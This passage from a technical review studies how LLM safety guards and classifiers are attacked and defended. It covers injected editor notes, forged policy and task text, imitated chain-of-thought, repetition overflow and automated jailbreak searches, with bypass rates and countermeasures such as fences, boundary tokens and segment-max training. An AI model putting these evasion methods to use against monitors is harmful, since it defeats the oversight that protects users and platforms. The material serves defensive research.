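where p is the probability of the chosen label and τ is a threshold. The aim was to set off the alarm on no more than about 5% of ordinary articles. To do this, the researchers scored 100 ordinary articles and set τ at the 96th-lowest value of 1 − p (101 × 0.95 = 95.95, rounded up). They then ran the attack on 200 other articles and left out those that a model had already given the attacker's label.

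| Model | Labels changed, plain note | Of those, no alarm | Labels changed, certain note | Of those, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 114 of 189 (60%) | 76 (67%) | 187 of 189 (99%) | 186 (99%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 50 of 192 (26%) | 27 (54%) | 192 of 192 (100%) | 192 (100%) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44 of 193 (23%) | 32 (73%) | 193 of 193 (100%) | 191 (99%) |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1 of 188 (1%) | 1 | 140 of 188 (74%) | 131 (94%) |
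| Jev 1.14 | 13 of 190 (7%) | 12 | 20 of 190 (11%) | 18 (90%) |

On gpt-6-luna, the plain note changed 114 labels in 189 attacks. The alarm caught 38 of these changes and missed 76, so 40% of the attacks succeeded undetected.

The alarm missed so many changed answers because the models were almost certain about most ordinary articles. An alarm that may go off for only 5% of ordinary articles can flag only the least confident answers. On the three LLMs, this meant a top probability below a cutoff of between 0.62 and 0.72, so a changed label with a probability of 0.73 did not trigger it. Confidence did separate changed answers from ordinary ones, with an area under the curve of 0.92 to 0.93, but that figure averages over all thresholds, including many that would give reviewers too many false alarms.

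The certain note was worse because it changed nearly every label on the LLMs and raised the median probability of the wrong label to between 0.96 and 0.99, far above the cutoff. The attacker didn't need to query the model or know the cutoff. The result was the same on film reviews, where the alarm missed 98% to 100% of the labels that the certain note changed on the LLMs.

The figures for the plain note are less stable. In a larger run that used 500 articles to set the threshold, the alarm missed 36% of the changed labels on gpt-6-luna, down from 67%. It still missed 95% for the certain note.

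A second opinion from another model helped only if that model resisted the note. When one of the three LLMs checked another's answer, it chose the same wrong label at least 99% of the time. Jev did so on only 10% to 12% of these articles, and using it as the second model caught most of the attacks on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. But the researchers also found a text that changed 78% of Jev's labels, after a short search for better wording with access to Jev's probabilities.

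Yao and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. A brief warning not to follow instructions in the article protected Microsoft-Decision-1 completely, but the certain note still changed at least 99% of labels on the LLMs. It worked much better to put markers around the article and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. With these stricter rules in the system message, the certain note changed only 2% of labels on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

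On gpt-6-luna the position of the rules made a large difference:

| Attack on gpt-6-luna | Rules after the question | Same rules in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Certain note | 33% | 3% |
| Certain note after a forged closing marker | 89% | 4% |

The role boundary therefore gave much better protection here than it gave gpt-oss-safeguard against Kanwat's forged tasks. But the researchers wrote only three texts aimed at the markers, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

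It is hard to know how much of this carries over to safety guards, because developers train guards to be suspicious of the content they judge but don't train news sorters to distrust an editor's note. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash also ran with reasoning turned off. The threshold problem should still carry over to any guard that is nearly certain about most ordinary content.

### Imitated reasoning

An attacker can also write a passage that imitates the guard's chain of thought and ends in a lenient conclusion. If the guard treats the passage as its own reasoning, it may accept the conclusion without checking it.

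Ye and colleagues tested this on models that answer users, not on guards. For each of 313 harmful requests, they had an LLM write false reasoning in the style of the target model, then placed it after the request in the user's message. Six OpenAI models had complied with 0% to 4% of plain requests and standard jailbreaks, but complied with 60% on average when the false reasoning was added. The rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 family.

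The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time and absurd ones, such as a rule that depends on the colour of the user's shirt, 60%. When the researchers rewrote the passages to keep the argument but remove the style of a model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The attack therefore relies more on imitating a model's reasoning than on persuasion.

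The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a passage's role (system, user, reasoning, answer or tool result) from the models' internal activity. They trained it on identical neutral text wrapped in each role's markers, so it could learn only the effect of the markers. When they applied it to the attacks, it gave the forged passages an average 79% probability of being the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten passages. Attacks also succeeded more often when this probability was higher, with 9% of attempts working among those with the lowest probabilities and 90% among those with the highest.

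An earlier version of the attack used invented policies. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner recounts that Ye and Cui added made-up deliberations about a policy to a user's prompt. One such policy allowed people with a lucky coin to receive restricted information. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity labelled this text as the model's own policy reasoning. The attack also worked on o4-mini. Other researchers have used different attacks on the safety reasoning of models that answer users. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b behaves unpredictably when a prompt mixes policies that allow and forbid a request.

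No one appears to have published a test of imitated reasoning on a guard. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard from the gpt-oss models, which were among the easiest to fool, so it may well have inherited the weakness. It also normally reasons about a policy, so a forged passage of policy reasoning would resemble its own. But if OpenAI trained it like Safety Reasoner, its further training rewarded correct labels, which may have taught it to check the content more carefully.

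A simple, direct test would start with posts that a guard flags under a policy whose exception doesn't cover them. Researchers would add one of three texts to each post: an argument that the exception applies, written in the style of the guard's reasoning; the same argument in ordinary prose; or neutral text of the same length. The version in ordinary prose would also supply the missing test of reasoned arguments. The test would also need posts that the exception does cover, because a guard that flags everything would resist every argument.

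## Fixed classifiers under the same attacks

A fixed classifier doesn't read a developer-written policy, so an attacker can't replace the policy with a forged one. But it may still have a prompt that an attacker can imitate. Llama Guard 3 receives a list of categories and a conversation with plain-text lines around it, all of which an attacker can copy. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small detector of hostile instructions, reads the text without a prompt around it, so an attacker has no format to imitate. Both models learned from examples what harmful text tends to look like, though, so an attacker can search for wording that makes them classify harmful text as harmless.

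In theory, fixed classifiers should be unaffected by forged rules, vulnerable to forgeries of their own prompt, and weak in ways that depend on their training. There is no theoretical reason to expect either design to do better overall, so comparing them requires tests.

### The same attacks on four tasks

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, two GPT models, three GLM models, Llama Guard 3 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 on the same attacks. Jev and the GPT and GLM models received questions like those a developer would write, so they represent guards that read their rules. The test did not include gpt-oss-safeguard.

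The guards had up to four tasks:

- **Moderation:** decide whether to pass, review or block a user's request, based on four yes-or-no questions about types of harm and one question about severity.
- **Hidden instructions:** detect a hostile instruction inside the result of a tool call.
- **Routing:** choose between finishing the user's task and taking the action that the attacker wants.
- **Phishing:** decide whether an email is phishing or legitimate.

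The researchers call the first three tasks rule-based because the answer depends on whether the text matches a listed hazard or contains an instruction. Detecting phishing requires an overall judgement of the sender, links, urgency and tone. They used 100 cases per condition and 50 attack variants from 13 families, including commands, excuses, forged fields, encodings, padding and automated searches, for a total of 64,478 calls.

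The table shows how the guards performed without an attack. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Guard | Moderation | Hidden instructions | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79%, 27% | 97%, 0% | 62%, 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79%, 15% | 95%, 0% | 64%, 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81%, 17% | 97%, 0% | 61%, 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88%, 12% | 98%, 0% | 79%, 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81%, 9% | 98%, 0% | 77%, 1% |
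| GLM-5.1 | 89%, 12% | 98%, 0% | 81%, 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | – | 30%, 9% | 52%, 10% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | – | 64%, 5% | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | – | 11%, 4% | – |

The missing figures limit what the test can show about fixed classifiers. Llama Guard 3 returns a single label and can't answer the five moderation questions, so the researchers left it out of the task closest to its purpose. Its categories cover harmful content, not instructions hidden in tool results, which probably explains the 30%. Prompt Guard 2 would have flagged no hidden instructions at the usual threshold of 0.5, so the researchers used a much lower one.

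They also sent the moderation and phishing cases again without any attack, to see how often a guard changed its verdict. On moderation, Jev changed 1.0% of its verdicts and the GPT and GLM models changed 4.8% to 8.6%. A bypass rate of 5% is therefore meaningful for Jev but could be noise for the others. Llama Guard 3 never changed its verdict on a phishing case.

### What the attacks did

| Task and attack | Jev | GPT and GLM models | Llama Guard 3 |
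|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation: commands and excuses | 0–1% | 0–6% | – |
| Moderation: forged approvals and verdicts | 0% | up to 9% | – |
| Moderation: asking only for a general explanation, for a training slide | 9% | GPT 54–56%, GLM 15–28% | – |
| Phishing: false statement that the email is a training example | 0% | 0–28% | 62% |
| Phishing: two forged verdicts together | 29% | GPT 28–33%, GLM 8–11% | – |

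All the figures are bypass rates.

The highest figure is for Llama Guard 3, a fixed classifier, which missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged when a single false sentence was added saying the email was a training example and not a real attack. It had flagged 52 of the 100 emails, so it still caught only about 20 (52 × 0.38 ≈ 20), while Jev still caught all 62 that it had flagged. The added sentence contains no forged rules or commands, so the attack must rely on something the classifier learned in training.

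The same kind of statement had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2, raising the share of hidden instructions it flagged from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained to detect injections treats any sentence about the input as a sign of an attack. If so, the statement might also make it flag harmless tool results. Two fixed classifiers from the same company can evidently react to one sentence in opposite ways, so it makes little sense to generalize about how fixed classifiers respond to false claims.

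Llama Guard 3 is also a general detector of harmful chat, and a company that needed a phishing filter would probably train one on phishing. The 62% figure shows that purpose-built safety classifiers can be very easy to mislead, but it may not apply to requests for weapons or malware.

The training-slide attack kept the harmful request but added a sentence asking only why someone might do such a thing, without instructions, for a slide that teaches people the warning signs. When the researchers tested the parts separately, asking for a general explanation got 32% to 57% of requests past the GPT and GLM models, while the teaching purpose got at most 6% through. Neither part alone worked on Jev. But a message that asks only for a general explanation may deserve to pass, and the researchers did not check what a chatbot would have answered, so the 54% to 56% for the GPT models isn't clearly a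 failure. Jev also resisted only narrowly, since the request for an explanation lowered its average severity score from 2.53 to 2.23, and a score below 2 can turn a block into a review.

Forged verdicts had no effect on Jev in moderation, but they got some phishing emails past it. A forged set of safety results got 19% of flagged emails through, a forged verdict from an earlier moderation service got 24%, and the two together got 29%. Fields containing only a claim of administrator approval or other authority got 3% to 5% through. With both forged verdicts, Jev and the two GPT models each caught about 43 or 44 of the 100 phishing emails, while the GLM models caught between 68 and 75. The GLM models had also done better before the attack.

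Li and colleagues conclude that Jev resists attacks when it has a clear rule to check but is more vulnerable when it has to weigh many cues. This is plausible, but the evidence for the greater vulnerability comes from only one phishing collection, all in English. On the routing task, no model chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time. However, the hostile text raised Jev's average probability for that action by 6.4 percentage points, more than four times the largest rise in any other model.

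Jev was robust on moderation, but it also raised the most false alarms of the six models, flagging 27% of harmless requests. It was the fastest on that task, taking 0.7 seconds per verdict while the others took 4 to 24. That speed also helps attackers, because an automated search against Jev ran about eight times faster than the same search against GPT-6 Astra. The search got 5 of the 50 requests past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance.

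Jev's confidence was below 0.7 on all seven requests that the training-slide attack got past it, so a developer who sends such verdicts to a human reviewer would have caught them. But in the earlier news-sorting test, most of Jev's changed labels were not flagged. Seven requests are too few to show whether low confidence reliably reveals successful attacks, and a 0.7 threshold could also send many ordinary messages to reviewers.

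### How many harmful texts the guards still catch

Kanwat's GuardRebind benchmark, which tested forged tasks on five guards, allows a more direct comparison because it includes gpt-oss-safeguard. The share of all harmful texts that a guard still catches under attack is

C = recall × (1 − bypass rate)

gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 113 of 200 harmful texts, a recall of 56.5%. An imitation of its whole task got 71.7% of those past it, so C = 0.565 × 0.283 ≈ 0.16. The table applies the same calculation to the other guards, using the forgery that Kanwat wrote for each guard's own format.

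| Guard | Weights | Recall, no attack | Bypass rate | Still caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 21 billion | 56.5% | 71.7% | 16% | 12.0% |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 50.0% | 71.7% | 14% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 89.3% | 81.7% | 16% | 27.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 28.0% | 73.6% | 7% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 62.3% | 100% | 0% | 15.8% |

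The first two guards read a developer's policy, and the other three are fixed classifiers. The fixed classifiers had no policy to overwrite, but that did not protect them from this attack. The best of them did as well as gpt-oss-safeguard, and the worst caught nothing.

The table is not a reliable ranking, because the models differ in size and in how often they flag harmless texts. The three fixed classifiers are all smaller than the two policy-reading guards, so their results may reflect size as much as design. Qwen3Guard flags 27.8% of harmless texts, and its recall would fall if it had to flag as few of them as Shieldstral does. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary messages, because the harmless texts include collections that sound dangerous. Under attack, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 flagged harmful texts less often than they normally flag harmless ones.

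The smaller sample for gpt-oss-safeguard adds more uncertainty. The range for its bypass rate is 65.2% to 78.5%, so the share it still catches could be anywhere from 12% to 20%, even before allowing for uncertainty in its recall. Its 16% is effectively the same as Shieldstral's 14% and Qwen3Guard's 16%.

Prompt format also changes what the attacker has to know and write. The forgery for Qwen3Guard was about 1,350 characters long, compared with 110 to 210 for the other guards. An attacker who didn't know which guard was in use might try one forged question and document with generic labels. On Llama Guard 3, that got 84% to 100% of flagged texts through, so the guard would still catch at most 10% of harmful texts. On Qwen3Guard, it got at most 18.3% through, so the guard would still catch about 73%. The equivalent catch rate for gpt-oss-safeguard is 49% to 55%. Qwen3Guard looks best against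 this attacker, but it also has the most false alarms.

Part of the problem is that the fixed prompts for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard contain an instruction to assess only the last user message. If the content ends with a forged user message, a model that judges only that message is arguably following its instructions. Kanwat also tried the attack on Llama Guard 4, which is newer and larger, with 12 billion weights, and all 29 flagged requests got past it. That result is harder to interpret, because the forged markers may have broken the hosting company's chat software instead of misleading the model.

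In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs more fairly. They used Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model, as a guard by giving it a prompt with a few worked examples, and tested it alongside ShieldGemma, which Google had made by training the same model further. When each system's threshold was set so that it refused 15% of harmless requests, the prompted guard resisted three standard attacks better than ShieldGemma. On a set of clearly harmful requests, the standard attacks never succeeded against the prompted system, but an attack built in stages against each of its parts succeeded on 71%. Further safety training evidently doesn't guarantee a more robust guard, and resistance to standard attacks is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

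### Added documents and repeated text

Harmless retrieved documents can change a guard's verdict, even without any forgery or false claim. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* found this with 6,795 harmful requests and five Wikipedia passages for each.

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on requests. The documents changed 24% of its verdicts, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, so it caught roughly 19 fewer of every 100 harmful requests. Across all five guards, the miss rate rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points. When the guards judged chatbots' replies, the documents changed 8.4% of verdicts on average. In a hand-checked sample of those changes, 64% were for the worse.

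One document was enough to cause most of the verdict changes, so length alone probably doesn't explain them. Random passages also changed verdicts, though usually less often than relevant ones. The gpt-oss models used the same classification prompt as the Llama Guards, so their greater stability on requests doesn't come from reading a developer's policy. Switching to high reasoning effort and telling the guards about the added context helped only marginally.

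Repetition exploits a different limit. Many small classifiers learn from texts of at most 512 tokens, then have to judge much longer ones. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Overflip*, took 100 short hostile prompts and repeated each one until the classifier changed its verdict to harmless. Five of nine small classifiers did so at least once:

| Classifier | Verdicts changed | Average length at first change |
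|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 92% | 4,960 tokens |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 87% | 9,424 tokens |
| Qualifire Sentinel v2 | 39% | 2,599 tokens |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 15% | 2,753 tokens |
| ProtectAI prompt-injection detector | 8% | 5,376 tokens |

The attacker only has to copy and paste the prompt, on average between 39 and 131 times, and the chatbot behind the classifier can still understand it. In a separate run on Prompt Guard 2 86M, repetition got 71 of 92 flagged prompts past the classifier, and GPT-4.1 mini complied with 41 of them. Harmless padding got all 92 through, but GPT-4.1 mini complied with only 28 because it often misunderstood the padded prompts.

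He and colleagues attribute the changed verdicts to a method for representing the distance between words that treats many long distances as the same. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the models that changed its verdicts is built on the newer Qwen3, and a second ProtectAI detector from the same family as the first never changed its own. The attack doesn't matter for a forum that limits posts to a few hundred words.

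General-purpose models and Jev may be less sensitive to length. When Li and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text, none of the six models missed more than 5% of them. But nearly all of those requests were far from the decision threshold, and they consider the result inconclusive for borderline cases.

### A constitution that the classifier never reads

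Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers fall between the two designs. They start from a written policy, called a constitution, which permits help with a student's chemistry homework, for instance, but forbids help with making banned chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers used the constitution to generate large amounts of synthetic training text, then trained one classifier for users' requests and another for Claude's replies.

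The classifiers don't receive the constitution when they run, so an attacker can't forge an amendment to it. Changing a rule means generating new examples and retraining the classifier. If the video-game forum worked this way, its moderators could add the exception for warnings to the constitution and have a model write thousands of example posts. They wouldn't have to search old posts for examples to relabel, but they would still have to wait for the new classifier.

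According to Anthropic, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful questions in a field.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. The original classifiers judged requests and replies separately, so attackers could ask Claude to disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for chemicals. The new "exchange" classifier reads each reply together with the request. To save computing power, a very cheap classifier called a linear probe first checks Claude's internal activity as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

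z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The researchers paid people to attack four versions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Version | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
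|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is the strongest published result for any guard covered here, but the differences between versions are less certain than they look in the table. One success in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.028 per 1,000, which is higher than the figure for the separate classifiers. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

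The refusal rate of 0.05% can't be compared with gpt-oss-safeguard's 12% on GuardRebind. Anthropic measured refusals on a month of real traffic, nearly all of which had nothing to do with weapons, while Kanwat deliberately included harmless texts that guards tend to flag. It is also much easier to keep false alarms rare on a narrow subject than under a policy that covers every kind of harm.

Attackers have since got past the deployed classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an automated search called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which it believes is the first fully automated method to produce universal jailbreaks against them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports that Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. The jailbroken models lost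 less than 5% of their performance on science questions, so they remained almost as useful to an attacker as before.

Most of the other 27 jailbreaks in that study got almost nothing past the classifier. One exception was a prompt injection, which reached 84% on two of the three protected models. An attacker can therefore still use text to influence the classifier even when the policy isn't in the input.

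The automated search sets off many flags before it finds a working attack, so UK AISI recommends monitoring across many conversations as well as judging each one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a later check that Anthropic has also added. After each reply, Claude assesses the safety of the conversation and suggests how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, prompted classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model. An attack that misled Claude during the conversation might also affect its assessment afterwards.

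## Defences in the prompt, in training and around the guard

The quickest way to defend a guard against forged policy text is to change the words around the content, which takes minutes and works even on a model that the developer can't retrain. Kanwat tested four such changes on Shieldstral, using the forged question and document that had previously got all 75 flagged requests past the guard.

| Change to the prompt | Bypass rate |
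|---|---|
| Warning in the policy about instructions in the content | Unchanged |
| Escaping the angle brackets in the content | 88% |
| Stripping labels from the content | 91% |
| Fencing the content with a one-off random marker | 93% |

Kanwat had predicted that escaping would stop the attack. Escaping failed, probably because the forgery also works with square brackets, colons or bold type. The warning did not apply, since a forged task need not contain an instruction. An attacker can't easily guess a random marker, but Shieldstral had presumably never learned that such a marker encloses untrusted text.

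Fences worked far better in the news-sorting test, where the system message gave general-purpose LLMs the rules for handling them. Shieldstral, a small classifier, barely responds to instructions in its input. That protects it from an attacker's commands but probably also makes the developer's warnings useless. Kanwat didn't try these defences on gpt-oss-safeguard, which follows instructions more readily, so a forum that uses it should test a fence before ruling one out.

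Azizi and colleagues tried to counter misleading option names by instructing the models to judge by the definitions alone. On LAYA-TD, the most harmful name still produced 99% false approvals, compared with 98% without the instruction. On Qwen2.5-7B, the instruction cut false approvals from "remediate", previously the most harmful name, to 4%. But when the researchers searched the same 198 words again, they found that "harpsichord" brought false approvals back to 100% under all six policies. The instruction did make the search longer, as ten random names produced 41% false approvals with it, compared with 88% without it.

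### A detector for forged labels

A developer can also put a simple program in front of the guard. Kanwat's detector flags any content that contains a chat control marker or a label-like string from a fixed English list, and passes the rest to the guard.

The detector stopped every attack in the styles used to train the defences described below. It missed 23.2% of attacks in new styles, and all the misses came from two families of attack with labels in other languages. Attacks with bold Spanish labels got past the detector 97.2% of the time, and those with Chinese labels did so 88.4% of the time. A longer list would catch both, but the attacker could then switch to a language it leaves out.

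Ordinary posts also contain labels, and the detector flagged 54.8% of a set of harmless FAQs, forms, chat logs and similar texts. Pattern matching has long produced this kind of error. Ponak and colleagues recall that in 1996 residents of Scunthorpe in England couldn't sign up for AOL because its profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name.

A less strict version cuts the content at the same strings, has the guard score each part and the whole, and keeps the highest score. It flagged only 9.8% of the harmless structured texts, but it missed the same foreign labels. It also requires another call to the guard for each part.

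A forum could avoid the list by splitting every post at its paragraph breaks, but false alarms would accumulate. If the guard wrongly flagged 5% of harmless paragraphs, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 23% of harmless five-paragraph posts (1 − 0.95⁵).

### Boundary tokens

Escaping and fencing both use text that an attacker can imitate or work around, whereas boundary tokens mark the content with something an attacker can't type.

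Each token in a model's vocabulary has an id number, and some tokens are usually reserved ones that the developers never used in training. Kanwat's software places one reserved token before the content and another after it. It converts the content to tokens separately and doesn't recognize special tokens when it does so. If an attacker types the name of a control token, it becomes ordinary text fragments, and no text a user enters can produce either reserved id. The software removes nothing from the content, so a forged label still reaches the model as plain text between the two reserved tokens.

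On their own, the boundary tokens did not lower the bypass rate, which was 76.8% with them and 75.0% without them. Kanwat had predicted this, because an unused token has no meaning for the model until training gives it one. Unlike parameterised queries in a database, the tokens do not enforce the boundary by themselves.

Some vocabularies also lack safe candidates. ShieldGemma's tokenizer still encodes 242 of its 249 added tokens as single tokens when special-token recognition is off, so an attacker could type them. The same is true of 12 of Qwen3Guard's 26 added tokens. A developer has to check each candidate before relying on it.

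### Training on the most harmful part

Kanwat's main defence trains the guard to give a post the score that its most harmful part deserves. Let f₀(x) be the score that the original guard gives to a text x on its own, and suppose an attacker has assembled the content c from parts s₁, s₂ and so on. Adding text to a harmful request doesn't make the request harmless, so the score for c should be at least as high as the score for every part. Some texts are harmful only in combination, so it should also be at least f₀(c). The lowest score that meets both conditions is

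target(c) = max(f₀(c), f₀(s₁), f₀(s₂), …)

Kanwat calls this the segment-max target. Suppose the original guard scores the wallhack advertisement 0.99 and the harmless question about the Harbour map 0.00. When the attacker joins them with forged labels, the guard judges the question and scores the whole post 0.02. The target is then max(0.02, 0.99, 0.00) = 0.99.

Training pushes the new guard's score p for the whole post towards the target t by reducing the cross-entropy loss:

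L = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

At the start p is 0.02 and the loss is about 3.87. Once p reaches 0.99, the loss is about 0.06. The guard therefore learns to score the post as if the forgery were not there.

The formula can be applied without knowing which part the attacker forged. This matters when the attacker reverses the order, posting the harmless question first, then forged labels, then the advertisement. A simpler target would be the original guard's score for the first text alone. That gives 0.99 for the ordinary attack, which is correct, but 0.00 for the reversed post, which trains the guard to ignore everything after a forged label. Kanwat also trained a guard on this simpler target. Its bypass rate was 2.1%, but it flagged only 0.8% of inputs in which a harmless text was followed by a forged task and something harmful. The segment-max guard flagged at least 95.5% of these inputs.

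Kanwat generated the attacks with a program, so the training software had the start and end of each part. The finished guard doesn't need this information and reads each post once. The training set had 16,250 examples, including harmless structured texts so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat every label as suspicious. Training took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The bypass rates below come from attack families, decoys and forged questions that the training left out.

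| Defence on Shieldstral | Bypass rate | Recall, no attack | False-positive rate | Harmless structured text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Boundary tokens, no training | 76.8% | 47.8% | 5.4% | 6.8% |
| Pattern detector | 23.2% | 47.9% | 5.9% | 58.6% |
| Scoring each part separately | 23.4% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| Segment-max training | 0.8–1.6% | 46.4–46.7% | 5.2–5.3% | 5.0% |
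| Segment-max training and boundary tokens | 0.9% | 46.9% | 5.3% | 5.8% |

(The detector's 58.6% includes texts that the guard itself flagged.)

The guard caught about 12% of all harmful texts under these attacks before training (0.471 × 0.25) and about 46% afterwards. Training can't raise this rate much further, because the new guard learns from the original guard's scores and so learns to miss the same texts.

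Accuracy appears to have fallen only slightly, with the area under the curve going from 0.81 to 0.80. Kanwat had set a limit of 0.01 on the loss for the version with boundary tokens, but the uncertainty range runs from a loss of 0.041 to a gain of 0.021, so the test can't show that the loss is within the limit.

On Llama Guard 3, the same training cut the bypass rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, in a slightly easier test that reused decoys from training. However, it also flagged more of the harmless texts that contained a harmless forged task, up from 2.4% to 22.5%, and Kanwat doesn't know why. This might matter little on a forum, because honest players have little reason to imitate the guard's prompt and the flag rate on ordinary structured text hardly changed. Kanwat did not train gpt-oss-safeguard, which returns only a verdict, so the training target would reduce to a yes-or-no rule that flags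 the post if the original guard flags the whole post or any part of it.

### Ordinary adversarial training

The more familiar approach is to train the guard on attacked texts with their correct labels, safe or unsafe. Kanwat did this with the same kinds of examples, and the result at first seems better than segment-max training. In a test with familiar decoys, the bypass rate was 0.9% to 1.1%, compared with 1.2% to 2.0% for segment-max training. Recall without an attack rose to about 84%, because the guard learned from the datasets' own labels instead of Shieldstral's scores. The false-positive rate also rose, to between 12.6% and 14.9%, but the area under the curve went from 0.81 to at least 0.92, so the guard had become better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

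This guard had also learned to ignore text that came after a forged task. When a harmless text came first and the harmful text followed the forged task, it flagged only 8.0% to 8.6% of the posts, while the original Shieldstral had flagged all of them. This is probably because each training example kept the label of its original text, so a harmless text with something harmful attached still counted as "safe". A cheat seller who discovered this could usually get an advertisement past the guard by putting the question about the Harbour map before the forged task and the advertisement after it.

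A developer who tested this guard only against the attack it was trained to resist would have released it. The obvious fix is to label each example by its most harmful part, using the datasets' labels instead of the old guard's scores. That might combine the higher recall with the better coverage, and it would take few resources to test.

### What an adaptive search still finds

All the attacks in these tests put the forgery after the request. Kanwat then tested an adaptive attacker, a program that could query the trained guard 300 times for each of 50 flagged texts. After seeing the guard's score, it could change the position, labels, decoy or forged question to lower that score.

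| Attack | No defence | Segment-max training | With boundary tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 654 known forms of the forgery, plus random changes to labels | 50 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Search guided by the score | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Same search, harmless text only | 35 of 50 | 26 of 50 | – |

Trying every known form rarely worked, but a search that followed the score nearly always did. In 34 of the 47 successes, the search had moved the forgery in front of the request, where it appeared in only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples. The boundary tokens helped only here. The difference between 47 and 34 comes from one training run of each kind, so its size is uncertain.

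Adding more examples with the forgery in front would be an easy improvement but would not solve the whole problem. On 26 of the 47 texts, the same search also succeeded with harmless user prompts and no forged labels. Those successes exploit the guard's general sensitivity to surrounding text, much as log lines and polite closings did on decision models. Kanwat also ran an attack that uses the model's gradients to build a 20-token string, and it beat the trained guard on all 20 texts tested.

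Someone posting on a forum sees only whether the post appears, not the guard's score. But the weights of Shieldstral and of a version with Kanwat's training are public, so an attacker can run the search on their own computer and post the text it finds. A forum that privately trained its own copy would make this harder, but how much harder depends on whether texts found on one copy also work on another, which Kanwat did not test.

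### Cascades and human review

Because a determined attacker can find inputs that get past any single guard, developers often arrange several checks in a cascade. A fast classifier screens everything and flags suspicious cases, a slower guard reviews those, and people decide the ones that remain doubtful.

OpenAI puts small classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner in this way for biology and self-harm. It tunes them for high recall, because any text they miss never reaches Safety Reasoner. Sometimes Safety Reasoner runs in the background, so the user gets a quick reply and OpenAI can still step in if it finds a violation. That works for text the company can withdraw or an account it can suspend, but not for a bank transfer.

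OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also distinguishes blocking safeguards from monitoring. It presents both, along with model alignment and sandboxing, as layers of defence in depth.

Suppose the video-game forum gets 10,000 posts a day and 200 of them break its rules. The rates below are invented. The first percentage in each row applies to harmful posts and the second to harmless ones.

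| Stage | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 200 | 9,800 |
| Fast classifier sends to the guard (95%, 10%) | 190 | 980 |
| Guard removes (80%, 2%) | 152 | 20 |
| Guard sends to moderators (10%, 5%) | 19 | 49 |
| Moderators remove (90%, 10%) | 17 | 5 |
| Removed in total | 169 | 25 |

The total recall is

R = r₁ × (r₂ + u × h) = 0.95 × (0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.85

where r₁ is the classifier's recall, r₂ is the share of the harmful posts reaching the guard that it removes, u is the share that it refers to moderators, and h is the moderators' recall. The guard reads 1,170 posts where it would otherwise have read 10,000, and the moderators read 68.

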